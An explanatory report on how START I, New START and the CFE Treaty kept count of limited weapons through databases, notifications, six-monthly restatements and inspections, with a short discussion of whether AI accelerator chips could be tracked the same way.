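# Data exchanges and movement notifications under START, New START and the CFE Treaty, and whether AI accelerators could be tracked the same way

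## What the treaties limited and how they kept count

Three arms control treaties from the last years of the Cold War and after depended on data exchanges and notifications to keep track of weapons. START I and New START covered the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and of the Soviet Union, later Russia. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) covered tanks, artillery and aircraft between the Atlantic and the Urals. In a data exchange, one state gives another a complete, updated database of the weapons that a treaty restricts. A notification is a formatted message that a state must send by a set deadline about a single event, such as the departure of a missile from its base. Some researchers have since asked whether the same methods could track AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models.

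### The three treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, in Moscow on 31 July 1991, after nine years of negotiation. The Soviet Union dissolved five months later, leaving strategic nuclear weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine. All four became parties to the treaty through the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) fact sheet *START I Entry into Force* (1995). The treaty could not enter into force until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had ratified it and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, which FAS says delayed it by nearly three and a half years. START I was in force from 5 December 1994 to 5 December 2009, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)*.

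Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed START's successor, New START, in Prague in April 2010. The treaty lasted fifteen years, although Russia suspended implementation in February 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

The CFE Treaty was much larger, with 22 original parties in two groups, the members of NATO and those of the Warsaw Pact. Its text (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 1993) set a ceiling for each group, so the total allowed in Europe was twice the figure in the table. The ceilings applied only within the "area of application", the parties' European territory from the Atlantic to the Urals, so Soviet tanks east of the Urals did not count.

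| Treaty | Parties | Items limited | Main ceilings | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I | United States and Soviet Union; under the Lisbon Protocol, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine in the Soviet Union's place | Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), their launchers, heavy bombers, warheads | Per side: 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads, with no more than 4,900 on ballistic missiles and 1,100 on mobile ICBMs | Signature 31 July 1991; in force 5 December 1994 to 5 December 2009 |
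| New START | United States and Russia | The same kinds of weapon | Per side: 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers; 1,550 deployed warheads | Signature 8 April 2010; in force 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026 |
| CFE | 22 states at signature: 16 in NATO, 6 in the Warsaw Pact | Battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters | Per group: 20,000 tanks; 30,000 armoured combat vehicles; 20,000 pieces of artillery; 6,800 combat aircraft; 2,000 attack helicopters | Signature 19 November 1990; in force 9 November 1992; no expiry date, but Russia withdrew in 2023 |

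Weapons subject to such ceilings or other restrictions are called treaty-limited items. START I gave the parties seven years to meet its ceilings, with interim limits of 2,100 deployed missiles and bombers after three years and 1,900 after five. The CFE Treaty allowed 40 months.

### What counted as one missile

A ceiling of 1,600 or 700 is meaningful only if both sides agree on what counts toward it. That depends largely on whether an item is deployed. Broadly, a deployed missile sits in or on its launcher, and a non-deployed one is in storage, repair, transport or testing. Negotiators cared most about deployed missiles, which a state could fire at short notice, but they also had to consider the others because a state could rapidly add stored missiles to its deployed force. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) calls this danger "breakout".

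Under Article III of START I, in FAS's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, each deployed launcher counted as containing a missile, even if the missile had been removed. Each type of missile also had an "attributed" number of warheads, which the parties multiplied by the count of missiles without inspecting them to see how many warheads they carried.

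The total could therefore differ a good deal from the number of weapons in existence. The United States emptied 50 silos of their Peacekeeper missiles by 2005 and 50 more of their Minuteman III missiles by 2008, but all 100 still counted because it did not destroy the silos. It also converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles. The Congressional Research Service notes that each boat still counted as carrying 24 Trident missiles with 8 warheads apiece, because the missile compartments stayed in place. Together, the four boats added 96 missiles and 768 warheads they no longer carried to the count, about an eighth of the American warhead allowance. The count for bombers could be too low, since an American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads but could carry up to 20.

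New START replaced the presumption with a count of what was actually deployed. An ICBM launcher counted as deployed only when it contained a missile, a change that the US Department of Defense highlights in its summary of the treaty, and each deployed missile counted for the warheads actually on it. Bombers still counted by convention as one warhead each, since neither side kept nuclear weapons loaded on them from day to day. New START set no ceiling on non-deployed missiles, but it confined them to listed kinds of facility, such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges, and allowed no more than 30 days in transit between them. The ceiling of 800 on launchers also limited the value of spare missiles, which are of little use without something to launch them from.

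The CFE Treaty similarly distinguished equipment in active units from equipment in storage. Of the 20,000 tanks each group was allowed, no more than 16,500 could be in active units. The rest had to be kept in designated permanent storage sites, each enclosed by a continuous fence at least 1.5 metres high with no more than three gates. Tanks did not count toward the limits if they were still being manufactured, were in museums, or crossed the area within seven days on their way elsewhere.

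The parties also had to settle when a weapon began to exist for treaty purposes, and when it stopped. Under START I a new missile entered the books when it first left its production facility. A silo entered them when the builders had finished the excavation and poured the concrete, or twelve months after they began to dig, whichever came earlier. A submarine's launch tubes entered them on the day the boat was first launched. Mobile missiles, launchers and bombers generally left the books only after their owner had converted or eliminated them by agreed procedures, which for a bomber meant cutting off the tail, separating the wings and cutting the rest of the fuselage in two. With both ends fixed, either side could do the sum for itself. For missiles it ran:

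missiles now = missiles at the start + missiles produced − missiles launched or eliminated

Moves between bases change where the missiles are but leave this total alone.

### Inventory, message, restatement, inspection

All three treaties kept their sums up to date by the same method, which has four steps.

Keeping count begins with an agreed starting inventory. For START I, this was the database in the Memorandum of Understanding, a document attached to the treaty, with data current as of 1 September 1990. The CFE parties exchanged figures at signature and had to notify their holdings again at entry into force. These figures mattered because they determined how much each state had to destroy. A state's "reduction liability" was at least the larger of its two declared holdings minus its permitted maximum. For example, a hypothetical state with a maximum of 4,000 tanks that declared 5,000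 at signature and 4,800 at entry into force had to get rid of at least 1,000. The drop of 200 between declarations did not reduce that requirement.

After that, each party sends a message for every reportable change. The US Department of State's *Notification Protocol* for START I required the parties to report an ordinary change in the data within five days. The message gave the number and type of the items, their location, the date of the change and, for a mobile ICBM, its unique identifier, a serial number that lets inspectors recognise the same missile again. New START extended unique identifiers to all the ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers it covered. The CFE Treaty was less detailed, recording the number of items of each type at each location.

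The parties exchanged a full new database every six months under START I and New START, and every year under the CFE Treaty. In principle, a recipient could work out what the new database should contain by applying every notification to the old one. If the new database differed from the expected one, someone had missed a notification, made a mistake or concealed something, and the parties could raise the matter before errors accumulated.

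Finally, inspectors compare the record with what is on the ground. Under START I, baseline inspections checked the initial exchange of data, data update inspections checked the later notifications and restatements, and new facility inspections checked the declaration of a new site. The treaty had twelve types of inspection and exhibition in all. New START cut the inspections to two types, with ten visits a year to operating bases and eight to other declared or formerly declared facilities.

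### An invented base with ten missiles

Suppose a missile base covered by New START has ten launchers and ten missiles with serial numbers 101 to 110. Missile 104 develops a fault and goes to a repair plant. Some weeks later the base receives missile 211 from a storage depot, and the crew installs it in the empty launcher.

| Day | Event | Missiles on record at the base | Launchers with a missile |
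|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting inventory | 101 to 110 | 10 |
| 40 | 104 leaves for repair; the owner notifies the move | 101 to 103, 105 to 110 | 9 |
| 75 | 211 arrives and goes into the empty launcher; the owner notifies this too | 101 to 103, 105 to 110, 211 | 10 |
| 181 | Full restatement of the database | The same ten | 10 |
| 200 | Inspectors arrive | The same ten | 10 |

Between day 40 and day 75, missile 104 is non-deployed and its launcher is empty, so the owner's total of deployed missiles falls by one. Under START I, the launcher would have counted as full throughout. The database now lists the missile at the repair plant, so it can still be tracked.

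When the inspectors come on day 200, their hosts give them a list of the missiles at the base and the number of warheads on each. The inspectors count the missiles, read serial numbers, and choose one missile at random to check whether it carries the declared number of warheads. If they find the ten missiles on the list, the record stands. If they find an eleventh with the serial number 104, the host must explain why it is there, because according to the record that missile is hundreds of kilometres away. A count of launchers alone would have been ten on both day 1 and day 200, and would not have shown that one missile had replaced another.

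### Satellites and declarations

The United States and the Soviet Union watched each other's missile fields from orbit long before START I. Treaties call these satellites and a state's other remote sensors national technical means of verification. Article IX of START I protected their use by barring each side from interfering with the other's satellites or using concealment to impede verification. But the ban on concealment had a large exception for cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases and deployment areas, and for environmental shelters for the weapons. The CFE Treaty exempted concealment that was associated with normal training, maintenance and operations.

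Even without those exceptions, satellites alone could not have kept count. Silos and submarines are large, take years to build and are hard to hide, so satellites can count them. START I presumed that every deployed launcher held a missile, which let each side count the launchers it could see instead of the missiles inside them. Mobile missiles were harder to count this way. When the Soviet Union began to deploy road-mobile and rail-mobile ICBMs in the 1980s, some in the United States doubted that the country could monitor them well enough to count them, and Washington at first proposed banning them. Spare missiles in storage buildings are harder still, because the roof hides them from satellites. Even when a missile is in the open, an image does not ordinarily show its serial number, so an analyst who sees one missile in March and one in June cannot tell whether they are the same missile.

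Declarations fill those gaps only if somebody can check them, because a state that wanted to keep 50 extra missiles would leave them out. The CFE parties acknowledged this in Article XIII, under which receipt of another state's data "shall not imply validation or acceptance" of it.

The declarations gave each side a record to check later observations against. Without a database, a photograph of a missile at a railway siding would prove little. Under New START, the Congressional Research Service points out, a non-deployed missile at an unlisted facility, or at a listed facility other than the one in its database entry, was itself a violation. The other side did not need to find the whole hidden stock or know the true total. Notifications also helped satellite operators know where to look. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the Votkinsk plant, and notice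 again when it arrived at its destination, which the Arms Control Association notes made the journey easier to follow by satellite.

Inspections worked by sampling. New START allowed a party to examine one randomly chosen missile (or three bombers instead) on each of its ten yearly visits to operating bases. If one deployed missile in ten carried an undeclared extra warhead, and the choices were random across the whole force, ten inspections would miss all of them with a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the cheating state would face roughly a two-in-three chance of exposure within a year. If only one missile in a hundred were overloaded, that chance would drop to about 10 percent, but the gain from cheating would also be small. Random visits to declared bases are much less likely to reveal a missile hidden at an undeclared site. START I added a right to inspect certain suspect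 sites for covert assembly of mobile missiles, but beyond that the parties depended on luck and their own satellites.

### AI accelerators

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models, mostly multiplications of very large arrays of numbers. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-center graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies install them by the thousand in data centers, and training a leading model uses a great many at once. Accelerators are among the few things in AI that a government could count, because each one has to be made in a factory and then sits in a particular building, whereas a finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

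Governments have a practical reason to want a count of AI accelerators. The United States has restricted exports of its most capable accelerators to China since October 2022, and it cannot enforce that policy without some idea of where chips go after their first sale. Researchers who study international agreements on AI have a more speculative reason. If states ever agreed to limit the largest training runs, each would want to know how many accelerators the others held and where, so some researchers have proposed chip registers.

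An AI accelerator is more like a spare missile in storage than any other item in the START databases. It is used indoors and looks the same from the outside as thousands of others of its type. Unlike the missile, it is small enough for one person to carry out of the building.

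## The shared databases and their six-monthly updates

The first figures in START I's database, the Memorandum of Understanding (MOU), were for 1 September 1990. According to a US government commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, the negotiators settled on that date in late 1990 to give each side time to study the other's figures before signature. By the time the two sides signed, eleven months after the date of the figures, some were no longer correct. The Soviet entries included a submarine with 12 launchers for SS-N-17 missiles, all of which the Soviet Union had since eliminated. The negotiators left the entry in and planned to delete it at the first update.

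### Sections and annexes

The MOU has four sections, mostly of totals, and ten annexes with the detail behind them.

| Part of the MOU | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Section I | Warheads and throw-weight (roughly, the weight of the payload) for each type of missile; warheads for each kind of bomber |
| Section II | Totals for the items under the treaty's main ceilings |
| Section III | Missiles that count for fewer warheads than their type originally did |
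| Section IV | Totals for items under lesser limits, such as test launchers |
| Annexes A, B and C | Missile bases, submarine bases and air bases, related facilities, and the weapons at each |
| Annex D | Missiles at space launch sites |
| Annex E | Facilities that the owner has eliminated under the treaty's procedures |
| Annexes F, G and H | Technical data on missiles, bombers and air-launched cruise missiles |
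| Annex I | Other lists, such as weapons on static display, each side's names for the various types, and inspectors' points of entry |
| Annex J | Rules for coordinates, site diagrams and photographs |

Section II was built up from Annexes A, B and C, so a reader could add up the bases and check the totals. In the 1990 data, tabulated by the Federation of American Scientists (1991), the United States had 2,246 deployed missiles and bombers and the Soviet Union had 2,500. To reach the ceiling of 1,600, they had to cut 646 and 900 respectively. Section IV listed 37 fixed Soviet test launchers. The limit of 25 on these applied earlier, from the treaty's first day, so the Soviet Union had to destroy 12 before then.

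The parties agreed on a notation to show why an entry contained no figure. "NONE" meant that the state had no such item, and a dash meant that the category did not apply to it. A blank meant that the data did not yet exist but that the state would supply them once they were available.

The negotiators also deliberately left some information out of the database. They listed a submarine in overhaul at its home base instead of at the shipyard, because listing the shipyard would have brought the yard under the treaty and inspectors might have seen sensitive equipment. According to the US commentary, this was acceptable because satellites could generally keep track of submarines. The database did not include conventionally armed long-range cruise missiles, which the parties told each other about only in notifications.

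Signing the document did not mean that either side accepted the other's figures as correct. According to the American commentary, the purpose was to prevent a state whose figure was questioned from replying that the other side had already "agreed" to it. The main exception was the initial missile data in Section I, where the parties agreed on how many warheads each existing missile type counted for.

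### The entry for a road-mobile base

The Soviet Union had nine bases for road-mobile ICBMs when it signed START I, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2015), a research website. Teykovo, northeast of Moscow, had 36 missiles, Yur'ya had 45, and Yoshkar-Ola had 18 and later 36. All were single-warhead SS-25s, and the Soviet total was 288. The table lists what Annexes A and J together required the owner to report for such a base.

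| Field | What it covers | Use to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Name and coordinates | The base and its reference point | Ties the entry to a place that a satellite can photograph |
| Deployed missiles and launchers, by type | 36 SS-25s at Teykovo | Adds 36 missiles and 36 warheads to the national totals |
| Non-deployed missiles and mobile launchers | Spares at the base | Shows what could reinforce the deployed force |
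| Fixed structures | The shelters in which launchers park | Shows where to look for launchers that are at home |
| Support equipment | Specialised vehicles that serve the launchers | Helps analysts recognise a missile unit |
| Restricted areas | The small zones where the launchers are based | Divides the base into places an inspector can visit |
| Deployment area | The larger zone around them, defined by the coordinates of its corners | Marks out where a launcher may ordinarily be |
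| Maintenance facility | Its name and location | Accounts for launchers and missiles under repair |

The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU* lists coordinates as a separate category of data and requires latitude and longitude to the nearest minute. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometres, which is precise enough to find a missile base but may not separate two similar buildings on neighbouring plots. If two places of the same type or appearance lay within a minute of each other, the owner had to add seconds. A second of latitude is about 31 metres. The other side could also complain that two listed places looked alike, and the owner then had 15 days to explain how to tell them apart.

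For each facility open to inspection, the owner also drew a site diagram to scale. It had to show every structure within the site boundary that held declared items, and every other structure that was intended for such items and large enough to hold them. The owner could leave out buildings whose entrances were too small for a missile to pass through, so inspectors arrived with a map of the places where a missile could be. If the owner had put up a new building since the last diagram, the escort gave the inspectors a corrected copy before the inspection began.

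Annexes F, G and H recorded the dimensions of each type, to the nearest centimetre below two metres and the nearest 10 centimetres above that. Photographs accompanied these figures. The owner had to photograph a road-mobile launcher in black and white, with its tarpaulins off, once with a missile and once without, beside a measuring rod marked in half-metre bands. The parties also agreed to exhibit their weapons to each other before the treaty entered into force, so that visiting teams could measure them and check the results against the annexes. Telling the types apart was important because a missile's type determined how many warheads it counted for.

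### An agreed number of warheads

Section I assigned each SS-18 an agreed number of 10 warheads, so the 308 SS-18s that the Soviet Union declared appeared in the database as 3,080 warheads. Some other entries in the 1990 data were calculated the same way.

| Missile | Deployed | Warheads attributed to each | Warheads in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-19 (Soviet) | 300 | 6 | 1,800 |
| SS-25 (Soviet) | 288 | 1 | 288 |
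| SS-N-18 (Soviet) | 224 | 3 | 672 |
| Minuteman III (US) | 500 | 3 | 1,500 |
| Trident I (US) | 384 | 8 | 3,072 |

START I let inspectors look at the front end of a missile, but only to confirm that it carried no more warheads than the agreed number. If they found fewer, the database did not change.

Under Article III of the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (Federation of American Scientists), a state could lower the agreed number of warheads for some existing missile types. The reductions could total no more than 1,250 warheads at any one time, and no missile's number could fall by more than four. The Soviet Union had already used much of its allowance at signature. It had cut the SS-N-18 from seven warheads to three, a reduction of 896 across 224 missiles, which left 354. For most types, a state that cut more than two warheads also had to destroy the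 platform that held them and fit a new one. Otherwise the state could have put the old warheads back in a crisis and exceeded its declared total without building any more missiles.

The first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads each, and each bomber beyond that counted as the number of cruise missiles it was equipped to carry. The United States declared 189 such bombers and 1,968 warheads for them. The first 150 account for 1,500 warheads, so the other 39 must have counted as 12 each.

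New types of missile also needed a counting rule, because a state could test one with two warheads and later deploy it with six. The basic figure was the largest number of warheads released in any one flight test of that type, including simulated releases. Some new types also had a minimum, calculated by dividing 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight by the weight of the lightest warhead tested and rounding down. For a hypothetical missile with a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms and a warhead of 150 kilograms, that is 800 divided by 150, or 5.3. The missile therefore counts as at least five warheads, even if its owner has only tested it with three.

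By the treaty's last year, Russia's entries far exceeded its actual force. In July 2009 it had 811 launchers and 3,906 warheads under START rules, but Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Force reductions in 2009* (2009) put the actual figures at 631 and 2,822. The START totals therefore still included 180 launchers and more than a thousand warheads that Russia no longer had in service.

New START counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile, which changed what the database had to hold. Suppose a state has 20 missiles of a type that START I counts as carrying eight warheads each, and has loaded 12 of them with four warheads and the other eight with five. START I would count 160 warheads, a total anyone could work out from the number of missiles. New START would count 88, and only the owner would know that figure until it declared it. The new rule made the record more accurate but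 harder to check from outside, because satellites can count silos but cannot see how many warheads are on each missile. The owner also had more to keep up to date, since removing one warhead from a missile changed the national total.

Part Two of the New START Protocol, rather than a separate memorandum, set out the categories of data that the parties had to provide. They first exchanged this data in March 2011, a month after the treaty entered into force.

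### The timetable for updates

The 1990 figures were more than four years old when START I entered into force on 5 December 1994. The parties had expected the figures to be out of date by then, and the first paragraph of the *Protocol on Notifications* (Federation of American Scientists) required each side to send a complete new set within 30 days, correct as of the day of entry into force.

After that, each party sent a full update within 30 days after the end of each six-month period. The first period began on 1 January 1995, the first day of the month after entry into force, so the periods ended in June and December. Twenty-nine updates were due on this schedule before the treaty expired. The last was the MOU of 1 July 2009, according to a comment on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Last START data exchange* (2009).

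"Full" meant every category of data, even if only one missile had moved since the last update. The parties later relaxed this slightly in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, where they settled questions about how to carry out the treaty. Under its Agreement No. 37, a state could replace any of Annexes D to I with a statement that nothing in it had changed. Data such as the length of an SS-25 was unlikely to change between updates, so neither side gained much from receiving it again. The parties still had to write out Annexes A, B and C, which held the numbers of weapons at each base, every time.

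States had to report some of the weapons that were easiest to hide more often. If a state declared a type of mobile ICBM retired, it had to restate the number and location of those missiles every three months for as long as it kept any. Other retired missiles stayed on the six-month schedule. The negotiators presumably wanted more frequent reports because a retired missile no longer belongs to a working unit with a known routine, and a mobile one does not need a silo.

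### Checking one database against the next

A recipient that applied every notification to the old database should have arrived at the same figures as the new one. For example, Russia's totals in July 2009 were 811 launchers and 3,906 warheads. The only change since January was the withdrawal of three single-warhead SS-25s, so the January totals were 814 and 3,909.

The exercise becomes useful when the two do not match. Here is an invented state with 77 missiles of one type at five sites.

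| Site | 1 January | Messages received since | Expected on 1 July | New database, 1 July | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 36 | 3 left for elimination | 33 | 33 | 0 |
| Base B | 27 | 2 left for repair | 25 | 24 | −1 |
| Repair plant | 4 | 2 arrived | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Elimination site | 0 | 3 arrived, 3 destroyed | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Storage depot | 10 | 2 arrived from the factory | 12 | 12 | 0 |
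| Total | 77 | 2 produced, 3 destroyed | 76 | 77 | +1 |

The owner probably made two separate mistakes. It moved a third missile from Base B to the repair plant without notifying the other side, and it reported the third missile at the elimination site as destroyed before the work was finished. If the two sides had exchanged only national totals, the recipient would have seen one missile too many but would not have known where to look for the error, and it would not have seen the unreported move.

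The recipient could then use a standard START I message to request clarification of a notification, and there was another for sending a correction. If the answer was unconvincing, inspectors could check in person, using up to 15 data update inspections a year. Because the owner restated its data every six months, a move on 1 January that it forgot to report would come to light by 30 July, provided its records were right.

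The shared data contained mistakes. According to the American commentary on the original MOU, the document swapped the American names for two versions of a Soviet bomber, the Bison A and Bison B. The U.S. Department of Defense's list of agreements reached in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission includes a still-confidential agreement that corrected coordinates and another that corrected technical data on the structures for rail-mobile launchers. American officials also had questions about rail spurs missing from the site diagram for Bershet', a base for rail-mobile missiles. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Supplemental Documents* (2002) record that they had no further questions once the two sides had reached an understanding about the spurs. The parties also improved the format. For example, they agreed to give each parking site for missile trains its own designation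 in the first update, according to the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements*.

Reconciliation cannot catch everything. If the owner swaps two missiles of the same type without reporting it, the count at a base stays the same, so only serial numbers can reveal the swap. A missile that the owner has left out of every record will never cause a mismatch.

### What the public could see

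A government that received START I data could publish much of it. Under the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* (2002), agreed in May 1994, a government could not release the text of the other side's messages, but after three months it could release the information in a six-monthly update. The July 2009 data were therefore due for release in October. Coordinates and the lists of serial numbers for mobile missiles stayed secret, and Annex J barred a recipient from publishing the other side's site diagrams. Because coordinates were a separate category, a government could remove them and release the rest of the database more or less intact.

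In practice the two governments published totals twice a year, and the United States gave the full unclassified MOU to anyone who asked for it. Kristensen writes in *New START Data Exchange* that he was told the United States released the document only on request because Russia objected to its publication. Even the totals were fairly detailed. A set reproduced by the Acronym Institute has separate tables for Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and the Russian table has a line for each type of missile.

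With the full MOU, outsiders could follow individual bases. Podvig (2006), an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, compared the data for January and July 2006 and found that most of the change came from the retirement of SS-25s. He could also see that the division at Yur'ya was still shrinking and that withdrawals had begun at Kansk and Irkutsk. One of his readers, a member of the public with no access to the notifications, then made the same comparison a treaty office would make. The reader noticed that Podvig's figure for SS-18s at Dombarovsky had gone from 40 to 46 between the two posts, and asked why.

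New START data was kept more secret. After the first exchange, an American official told Kristensen that "all exchanges are classified and will not be subject to release", with the possible exception of some very general numbers. Kristensen argued that this was a step backwards, because the United States and Russia hoped to bring other nuclear states into later agreements and needed to set them an example of openness. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Where is the New START data* (2011) argued that the two governments were undermining transparency, which it called probably the treaty's most valuable element. Some general numbers were published, and the index of posts at Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces lists New START figures for March and September, ending with March 2023. The figures for Russia were little more than totals to compare with the treaty's limits.

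The two governments still received the detailed data, so none of this weakened verification between them. Everyone else could see that Russia's total had dropped by 20 but no longer where. Commercial satellite images made up for some of this loss. By 2015 Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces had posted map links for Russia's road-mobile missile units, the kind of location that START I had forbidden the American government to publish. But an image of a base does not show how many missiles belong to it on a given date.

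## Which changes and movements had to be notified, and how fast

Between six-monthly updates, each side kept the other's copy of the START I database current by reporting its own changes. The Notification Protocol set out which events a state had to report, by when, and what the message had to contain. The parties later numbered every kind of message, and the list that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces with the protocol runs to 153. Many covered administrative matters, such as flight plans for inspectors' aircraft and requests for spare parts for the machines that played back recordings of missile tests.

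### What START I required

The table lists the messages that did most to keep the inventory correct. Relocations and dispersals of mobile launchers had rules of their own.

| Event | Deadline | What the message had to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in the data that no other rule covered | Within 5 days | Number and type of the items; location, with coordinates; date; serial number of any missile for a mobile launcher |
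| A non-deployed missile completes a transit | Within 48 hours of arrival | Number and type; places and dates of departure and arrival; mode of transport; serial number of any missile for a mobile launcher |
| A bomber's visit to another listed facility passes 24 hours | Within 8 hours of passing that mark | Number and type; home base; facility visited; date and time of arrival |
| The visiting bomber leaves | Within 24 hours of departure | The same, with the date and time of departure |
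| A new facility | At least 30 days before the first missile, mobile launcher or bomber appears at it or leaves it | Name, function and coordinates |
| A new missile production plant | At least 90 days before the first missile or first stage leaves it | Name and coordinates; type to be produced; planned date of the first exit |
| Excavation begins for a new silo | Within 5 days | Type of missile; name of the base; coordinates of the silo; date the digging began |
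| Planned force levels for the end of the year | By 1 February | Planned numbers of deployed missiles, launchers and bombers, by type; numbers to be converted or eliminated |
| A lower attributed number of warheads for the missiles at a base | At least 30 days ahead | Type of missile; new number; base; planned date |
| Conversion or elimination under the treaty's procedures | At least 30 days before it starts | Items; where they are and where the work will take place; procedure; planned start |

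The five-day rule in the top row applied only to events that had no rule of their own. A state needed to send only one message per event, however many entries the event changed, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*. For example, moving a missile from a base to a repair plant changed the figures for both places, but one transit report was enough because it named both places and the recipient could correct both entries from it.

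Some rules covered changes that a tally of production, launches and eliminations would have missed. The United States had a long-standing arrangement with Britain for transferring submarine missiles, and had to report each transfer within 48 hours of completing it. If a state lost a weapon in an accident, it had to report the approximate or assumed location, the assumed date and, if known, the circumstances. A state that lost a submarine and its missiles at sea would have had to remove them from its count even if it did not know exactly where they were.

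### Why some notices came before the event

START I mostly required advance notice where the other side had something to prepare. The clearest example is the rule that a party had to give 90 days' notice of a new production plant. The other side might have had the right to station monitors permanently at the plant's gates and around its perimeter, and the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications* explains that it needed time to prepare for this. For some plants, including any that made missiles for mobile launchers, the owner also had to promise to supply a site diagram within 48 hours of the notice. Eliminations also required advance notice, because inspectors had to reach the site before the owner began cutting up the weapon.

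A state had to give notice 15 to 30 days before an exhibition, at which it showed a new kind of missile to the other side. The 15-day minimum gave the other side time to assemble and send a team.

Satellite operators could also use advance notice to decide when to look. A state had to give 48 hours' notice before the first prototype of a new missile left its plant. When a submarine left a covered hall where workers had converted its launch tubes, the owner instead reported the exit within 24 hours afterwards, because a satellite might not have detected it. The other side then knew to look for the submarine.

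For ordinary movements, a report afterwards was more accurate, because an owner could not give the actual arrival date of a missile that was still on a train. The owner presumably also preferred not to announce the journey in advance, since a missile is more exposed in transit than behind a fence. A late report of a new silo did little harm. Digging a silo takes months, so a satellite had plenty of time to photograph the hole after the notice came. The notice also gave the date excavation began, which set the latest day the silo could be added to the records.

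The 1 February message was different because it reported a plan, which was not binding. Bush and Gorbachev had agreed on the message at their summit in June 1990. It showed each side how the other meant to reduce its forces to the treaty's ceilings and, later, how it meant to manage the force that remained. A state could end the year with fewer weapons than it had planned without sending a correction. If it expected to have more of any type, it had to say so at least 30 days before the change. According to the American analysis, if a fire at an elimination facility left a state with more weapons than planned, the state would simply give notice as soon as possible.

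For most activities, the owner had to send a new notice if the delay was longer than twice the required notice period. A new plant could therefore fall up to 180 days behind the announced date, and other new facilities up to 60 days. Eliminations had a tighter limit because inspectors might already have been preparing to travel. The owner had to report a change of plan at least five days before the scheduled start, and a delay of more than five days required a new notice. This proved too strict for last-minute delays, so the parties later agreed that an owner who discovered a delay less than five days before the scheduled start could report it up to 12 hours after the scheduled date.

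### How old the record could be

Even if both sides met every deadline, the database was always a little out of date. Suppose a non-deployed missile leaves a storage depot on day 0. Under START I its owner did not have to report the departure separately, so the other side's database still places the missile at the depot. The missile could be in transit for up to 30 days, and the owner then had 48 hours to report its arrival:

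longest time the location can be wrong = 30 days in transit + 2 days to report = 32 days

Most journeys would have been much shorter. If a missile spends five days on a train, its location in the database is wrong for at most seven days.

A state's missile records can be wrong even when it obeys every rule. Suppose a state has 300 non-deployed missiles, each of which moves twice a year on a five-day journey, and always takes the full 48 hours allowed for notification. Each move then leaves an entry wrong for seven days. That gives 300 × 2 × 7 = 4,200 missile-days of wrong entries a year, or about 12 missiles listed in the wrong place on an average day. If every journey took the full 30 days allowed, the figure would be about 53.

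The limit on transit time stops an owner from claiming indefinitely that a missing missile is in transit. If inspectors visit a depot and find 19 missiles where the database lists 20, the owner can reply that the missing one is in transit, which may well be true that day. But a missile that was already on its way must arrive and appear in a transit report within 32 days. If no report comes by then, the owner has broken a rule, whether or not anyone ever finds the missile.

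The delay was much shorter for bombers. A bomber's visit to another base became reportable after 24 hours, and the owner then had eight hours to send the message, so up to 32 hours could pass before the other side learned of the visit. Visits shorter than 24 hours did not have to be reported. The negotiators apparently thought tracking every flight was not worth the trouble.

### What New START changed

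New START kept the same approach but required the parties to report more kinds of events, and often gave them more time. The United States followed these rules until 1 June 2023, when it began withholding its notifications in response to what it called Russian violations, according to the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025).

| Event or rule | START I | New START |
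|---|---|---|
| First full database | Within 30 days of entry into force | Within 45 days |
| A non-deployed missile moves between facilities | Within 48 hours of arrival | Within 5 days of the change at each facility |
| A missile goes into or comes out of a launcher | No message needed for the launcher count, since nearly all launchers counted as full | Within 5 days |
| A missile leaves its production plant | 48 hours ahead for the first prototype of a type | 48 hours ahead for every solid-fuel missile |
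| A major bomber exercise ends | Within 8 hours | Within 48 hours |
| Serial numbers | Missiles for mobile launchers only | All ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers |

Under START I, each side sent its serial numbers in a list separate from the main database, within 30 days of entry into force. The list gave the location of every missile built for a mobile launcher, or its destination if it was in transit. The two sides counted silo and submarine missiles but did not identify them individually. Under New START, the serial number became part of the ordinary record, and the owner had to quote it whenever the item moved or changed status.

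Part Four of the New START Protocol required notification at least 48 hours before a solid-fuel missile left its plant. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the message gave the missile's type and serial number and the name and coordinates of the plant. As under START I, a missile first counted when it left the plant, so this message was in effect its first record. A missile that never appeared in one of these messages could not legitimately have been added to the records later.

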